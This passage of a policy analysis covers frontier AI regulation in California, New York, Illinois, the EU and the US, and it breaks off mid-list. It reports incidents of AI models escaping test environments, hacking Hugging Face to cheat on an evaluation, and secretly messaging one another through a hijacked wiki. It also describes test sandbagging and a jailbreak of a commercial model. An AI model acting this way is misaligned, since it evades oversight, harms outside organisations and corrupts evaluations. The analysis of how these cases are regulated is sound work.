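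If California had accepted compliance with the Code as compliance with its own law, it would mainly have lost public information and the power to enforce the rules itself. It might also have lost an alignment requirement. California can require a developer to report a model that deceives it even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the serious incidents that CSIS lists for the EU are harms and security breaches. A developer that reported only what the Code required could probably have left some cases of deception unreported.

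The federal option, a testing agreement with CAISI, was much weaker. nomadsvagabonds notes that CAISI focuses on national security, that its results may be classified and need not be public, and that California could not enforce such an agreement. Because either option would have been enough, a company that found the Code burdensome could have met California's requirements with the testing agreement alone.

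### What California enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The recognition clause in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is far narrower than the one Lehane had proposed. It covers the reporting of critical safety incidents. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow in place of California's own reporting rules.

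The federal text must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to use the clause. It then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it complies with the federal ones, and breaking the federal ones also breaks California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

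The clause covers only incident reporting, meaning the 15-day and 24-hour duties. A large developer that uses it must still do everything else in the law:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
- send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- obey the whistleblower rules.

The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal. A testing agreement with CAISI should not qualify either, because it is a deal with one company rather than a law, regulation or guidance document. But if CAISI published guidance on incident reporting, Cal OES could designate it even if it was voluntary at the federal level. The guidance would then be binding under California law on any developer that chose to follow it.

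"Substantially equivalent" leaves Cal OES some discretion. Suppose a federal rule had the same deadlines as California's but covered only incidents that injure people, and so left out deception. Cal OES would have to decide whether the federal rule was weaker overall. For alignment, the omission would matter more than a few days' difference in the deadline.

Under another provision, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a CAISI agreement counts as such a contract and forbids the developer to disclose something that SB 53 requires it to publish, the agreement would prevail on that point. The rest of the law would still apply, whereas under Lehane's proposal, signing the agreement would have been enough to satisfy the whole law.

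California turned down the broad exemption, but legislators weakened the bill in other ways. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, they removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made the assessments of internal use confidential. They also narrowed some categories of incident to cover only those that actually cause harm.

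The committee explains these changes as responses to the bill's opponents in general. It lists Anthropic among the supporters and several trade associations among the opponents, but OpenAI is on neither list. The recognition clause was in the bill by 5 September, less than a month after Lehane's letter, but the committee does not connect the two in its analysis. It says only that the clause may help lead to a national standard on incident reporting. It is therefore hard to establish whether the letter had any influence.

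### New York, Illinois and "reverse federalism"

Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version required incident reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

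Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and the final text is much closer to California's SB 53. CSIS reports that New York adopted SB 53's size and revenue thresholds and dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, with 24 hours for imminent danger. Copying California made the law lighter but also added an alignment requirement, because the risks it covers now include loss of control.

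Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It has the same reporting deadlines as California's law but also requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and had by then endorsed California's law too, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*.

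Lehane uses "reverse federalism" to mean getting enough large states to pass matching laws that the laws amount to a national standard. Politico's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, from May 2026, describes it as a backup plan while Congress was deadlocked. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

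OpenAI still wanted to limit what states did. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep" and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI's 2025 letter had made the same argument about testing, but Lehane used it to support a division of labour in which states would keep their disclosure and reporting rules.

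In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the law "an important foundation for frontier AI safety in California". The company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

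In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects OpenAI's request to that incident.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which is hard to show when a model breaks into another company's systems to cheat on a test. OpenAI's proposed amendment would address this kind of conduct.

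In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California needs to do more to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, to build its capacity for evaluating models, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The title describes SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

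The second half of that approach is still underdeveloped. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but submissions are confidential, and Cal OES does not have to publish aggregated incident information until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues point out that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Strict decisions on these points would give the law some force, but lenient ones could leave it close to what the large developers were already doing. The state is at least gaining expertise, since one of the people who wrote the report now works at Cal OES. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

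### Why OpenAI changed its position

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This omits the company's lobbying against the bill in 2025, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The same post endorsed four more California bills awaiting Newsom's decision. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

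**Persuasion** explains part of this. OpenAI asked for monitoring rules just after the Hugging Face incident, in which it discovered what unmonitored models could do, and it says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have asked for something less burdensome. But the incident came too late to explain why OpenAI began supporting state laws, because Lehane had already described that strategy to Politico in May.

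Defeat better explains OpenAI's earlier change of position. California had refused the exemption and passed SB 53. Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025, so OpenAI could not count on the federal government to remove the state rules. The law was also fairly easy for OpenAI to accept, because the version Newsom signed left out the audits and larger penalties proposed earlier. Wiener's office had argued in a California Senate press release that SB 53 mostly turned the developers' voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI could support it without changing much of what it did.

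The change may also have given established developers a new advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could create a "moat" around those developers, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. He also thought the protections might be necessary even if they had that effect. OpenAI made a similar point about costs in 2025, when it wrote that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but early-stage teams often could not.

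The argument that regulation protects OpenAI from start-ups is weak while SB 53 keeps its present thresholds. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models, so most start-ups are exempt from them. OpenAI is more likely to gain against its large rivals, because if it already pays for close monitoring, it benefits when they have to pay too. Anthropic publicly made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

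OpenAI probably gains more from uniform rules. In 2025 it wanted California to accept compliance with other frameworks, and by 2026 it wanted other states, and eventually Congress, to adopt California's rules. Either way, it would have one set of rules to follow. The 2026 approach resembles regime shifting more than it resembles the 2025 request. Developing countries did something similar when they obtained favourable texts from the WHO and then took them to the WTO, although OpenAI's task is easier because the rules it is promoting are already law.

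Whether this weakens safety depends on what Congress does with the state laws. A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could override them and turn California's requirements into a maximum. OpenAI says that harmonisation does not mean freezing requirements, and its support for audits in Illinois is some evidence that it is sincere. It has also accepted a law whose recognition clause requires equal strictness, which its own proposal did not. But OpenAI has not yet had to choose between a national rule it likes and a state that wants a stricter one, and Lehane promised to keep supporting state legislation only until Congress acts.

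## Codes and technical standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's Code of Practice was a month old when OpenAI asked California to accept it in place of state rules. In Europe, the Code supplements the law rather than replacing it. The AI Act sets general duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", and leaves the detail to the Code and to harmonised standards. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the Code. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that scores borrowers or sorts job applications, can follow the standards, which come from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. The Code matters more to frontier developers, but the standards also apply to them if they sell a high-risk system themselves.

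### How the two texts get their legal effect

The Act gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, until 2 May 2025 to have a code of practice ready. The Office recruited independent experts, who took comments on several drafts and published the final text on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but no standards body voted on it.

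The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory has broken the law.

**Harmonised standards** have a stronger effect but take longer to produce:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. It did this for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
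2. JTC 21, whose secretariat is the Danish standards body, drafts the texts.
3. National standards bodies collect comments in a public enquiry and vote.
4. The Commission checks that a standard covers the Act's requirements and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the listed standard gains the presumption of conformity.

If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, with the same legal effect.

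Under the Act, providers of the most capable models may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. Following the standard would then give them a stronger presumption of compliance. The work of writing detailed rules on loss of control would pass from experts chosen by the AI Office to a committee where company employees do much of the drafting. A developer that disliked the Code could therefore pursue regime shifting within the EU's procedure.

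The Code also has a recognition clause. Samwald and colleagues accept that signatories might follow an international standard instead of the safety chapter wherever the two overlap. Anything a standard leaves out remains a commitment under the Code, so the clause is much narrower than the one OpenAI wanted in California. The clause will be of little use for alignment until ISO publishes standards on deception or loss of control.

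### What the safety chapter requires

Every signatory to the chapter must assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests understate the model's abilities. But each developer sets its own tiers, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

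Samwald and colleagues define deception during evaluations to include a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. Testers need adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

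The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model is released, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check some of the model's behaviour for themselves instead of relying on a score. After release, outside evaluators usually get free access to the model, and the developer cannot normally block publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

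The chapter does not name a particular test for deception, so "state of the art" has to serve as the measurement standard. This means the standard can change as the science advances, but it also makes it easier to dispute whether a developer's test was good enough.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage. It has ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

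These categories leave out some failures of alignment. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. OpenAI called it misalignment. The company filed an incident report with the EU, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The timing matters because the Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

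### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed all three chapters of the Code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission had listed 28 in April. Eight of those names, none of them a frontier developer, had since disappeared from the list, and one organisation had joined.

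Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). His statement did not specify those measures, so the second objection is hard to assess. The Code is far more detailed than the Act, as a code of practice is meant to be.

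xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

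A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If its model is capable enough to pose systemic risk, the provider must still:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Signing the code of practice mainly makes compliance easier to prove. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since it requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

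Meta's refusal to sign the code is not forum shopping in the usual sense, because Meta remains under the same law and the same regulator. By refusing, it gave up a ready-made way to prove compliance, but it can still argue that doing less is enough. xAI accepted only part of the code, but that part includes the chapter with the alignment requirements.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Euronews). The group argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights.

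The group put its figures to the European Commission before publishing. The European Commission (2025) replied in writing that inclusive standard-setting was a priority. It also said that it was much more involved than usual, with several officials following the work to keep the standards in line with the Act. This is a partial answer, because officials can catch a draft that contradicts the law but can't easily supply the objections that a missing patients' group or trade union would have raised.

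Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the adoption of these standards, titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

Companies' 55% share of the participants does not give them 55% of the votes, because national standards bodies cast those. But participants settle most of the wording before the vote, and companies can afford to send people to years of meetings. The figures are good evidence that companies have an advantage in drafting. Showing that they used it to weaken a standard would require comparing successive drafts and finding out who asked for each change.

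### How ISO standards become European ones

Two agreements connect the European committees to their international counterparts. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991, and IEC and CENELEC signed the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. Under both, the European bodies can adopt a finished international standard, or the two sides can develop a text jointly and vote in parallel to approve it as an international and a European standard at the same time. Either side can lead the work under the Vienna Agreement. The Frankfurt Agreement favours the international side, since CENELEC normally offers new projects to IEC first.

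JTC 21's official scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering whether to adopt standards from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 became a European standard this way in 2023. Companies that sell worldwide have an innocent reason to like this route, because they can follow one text instead of two.

However, adoption does not bring the presumption of conformity. Europe also adopted ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risks, but it uses ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its high-risk duties protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage the risks to its own profits well under the ISO guidance and still turn down borrowers unfairly.

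JTC 21 began a separate standard on risk management. It also judged that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, and drafted its own text, prEN 18286. In this case, a weaker international text did not enter EU law through ISO. But writing new standards instead of adopting finished ones probably slowed JTC 21's work.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

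The Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and the first of the standards, prEN 18286, reached public enquiry only in October. That month, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let a standard go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote, and assigned small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Even with these measures, they aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, months after the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August.

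In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the original proposal gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems about six months to comply once the Commission decided that adequate standards, common specifications or guidance existed. The leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that the proposal also set a final compliance deadline of 2 December 2027 for these systems.

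Under the law as passed, the duties instead begin on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline.

Lawmakers gave the late standards as a reason for the delay. The original proposal supports this, because it linked the start date to the standards, which would have been unnecessary if the only aim was delay. By comparison, the Act's duties on general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, three weeks after the Code of Practice was finished.

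The standards were not the only cause. The law firm CMS also mentions late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. There was also political pressure. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

The late standards made a delay much easier to justify, but lawmakers had alternatives when they chose it. The EU could have let companies prove compliance in other ways, as Meta must do for its models, although that would have been expensive for companies and difficult for new national authorities. The Commission could also have written common specifications.

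Makers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems gained an extra 16 months before their duties under the Act start. Leaseurope points out that these systems include credit scoring, which its members use. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly, so the delay probably leaves more of them outside the rules. The people these systems assess go without the protection of those duties for the same 16 months.

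Frontier developers gained less because the Omnibus did not postpone their duties on general-purpose models. They may benefit indirectly if customers can build high-risk products on their models with less paperwork. They also came under closer central supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes, and the Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. This gives a company like OpenAI less opportunity to seek a lenient national regulator.

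If late standards postpone a duty, companies that help write the standards have an incentive to work slowly. The original proposal would have built this incentive into the law, at least until the final date, while the fixed dates largely remove it. There is no good evidence that companies on JTC 21 slowed the drafting on purpose, and ten new standards on a fast-changing subject would have been hard to finish in two years anyway.

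### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models had applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, and restrict or recall them. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a company can also face a fine just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

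These powers matter because the Commission previously depended on developers' goodwill. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. But the Office is small for its task, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises it (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

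Two incidents from that summer have become the first test. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to Euronext. Earlier, in May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report on that case (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

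The Commission had sent its first formal information requests by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited Euronews as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One subject of the requests was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

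In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Politics may affect what happens next. After the Commission fined Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs. A fine under the AI Act could bring a similar response.

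### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies' best defence may be that they were doing research. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escaped from a laboratory test and hacked real organisations does not fit that definition well.

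The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The Act's preamble lends this some support by saying that providers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A preamble can guide how a court reads a law but does not itself create duties. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

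Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation that centers on when a company places something on the market, so it is hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

The research exemption has limits even for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may fall under the Act, so calling something research is not enough to exempt it. A company would also have a weaker claim to the exemption if it tested a model that was already on sale.

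OpenAI and Anthropic face a further difficulty because both signed the Code. Samwald and colleagues apply its commitments to a model's whole life, including development before release, and signatories are to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, so breaching it during exempt research might not lead to a fine. But a company that promised to manage these risks before release will find it awkward to argue that nobody may check whether it did.

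The outcome matters for alignment because developers often first see a model deceive people or escape its limits during testing. If the exemption covers testing, the EU could act on such behaviour only once the model is on the market. California's law might not cover it, since that law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack either. Developers would also have a reason to use their most capable models only internally for longer, because the European rules would be weakest there.

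## The US government's use of testing agreements, export controls and a voluntary accord

European law puts most duties on frontier developers in a single act with one main enforcer. The United States has no federal equivalent, so officials who want to influence a model's release have to choose among tools that different agencies control under different powers. Since 2024 they have used testing agreements, a voluntary framework for early access, export controls, and an accord with large developers. Research on forum shopping mostly concerns bodies that several governments share, but a government with overlapping powers can make the same kind of choice domestically.

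### Testing agreements and the new mandate

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too, which closes much of the gap in developer coverage.

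President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's brief had covered national security, public safety and individual rights. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore both tests American developers and defends their interests abroad. It can still examine whether a model deceives people, but its new brief gives that no special priority. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from safety, including the alignment of models with human values, to security.

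### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began working on a response. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model";
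- design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. Those agencies were the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

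The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement through this order anyway. The order invokes no statute that would allow one, and courts would quickly have blocked it.

However, the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order separately preserves any authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department had such authority and used it ten days later.

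The order contains no alignment requirement. Because the framework's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that deceived its developer but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a model's risks.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign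 nationals access to either model.

The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that a particular activity needs an export licence. Chip companies that sell to China have received them fairly regularly. The government did not publish this one or give its legal basis. According to Just Security, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable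 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

It is doubtful that the law extends that far. Customers of Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the letter targeted the models rather than any particular output. If the department was trying to control future outputs, it contradicted its own position that potential access does not count as a "release". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not undergone interagency review and had not needed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

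The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the dispute, says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when given the reported tasks, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

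Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version, but if it is accurate, the government took a model off the market over something customers could already do with older models. It is unclear whether Lutnick consulted CAISI, which is part of his department, before sending the letter.

The administration may have chosen export controls for speed, since the letter took effect at once and the voluntary framework was not due until August. It may also have wanted to pressure Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, the administration turned to compulsion after persuasion failed. The two sides were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had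 labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Anthropic afterwards promised the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

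Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic therefore stands to gain if officials adopt the scale, although they clearly needed an agreed way to decide when a jailbreak justifies action.

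### The argument that this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in late June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. It also told the government who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the resulting arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner had made the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.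 Congress never explicitly granted that power. OpenAI formally agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but worries that nobody could detect an abuse. For instance, officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

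The criticism extends beyond Trump's opponents. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order established involuntary preapproval.

The administration has made the claim harder to check by keeping its framework secret. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in early August the administration invited the leading developers to review a draft but published no details of how they would submit models or how officials would test them. The companies could therefore comment on rules that the public could not see. Conner's October article lists some of the questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great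 deal in Europe, where the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since August. If the US government forbade a developer to hand over a model that the EU demanded, the developer would have to break either US or EU rules.

De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments have good reason to review powerful models before release and to classify some of the technical details. But export law has long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so that companies could work out whether a rule applied to them. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, along with a deadline after which a developer may release the model, written reasons for any restriction and a right of appeal. The government has instead been moving towards less transparency. Days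 after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for what happened in June and July, when two leading developers waited for the government's agreement before selling their best models. It is harder to say whether the word still fits, because a developer can in principle decline to take part, and no outsider knows whether another letter would follow. That uncertainty gives developers a reason to cooperate.

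### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four parts:

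1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
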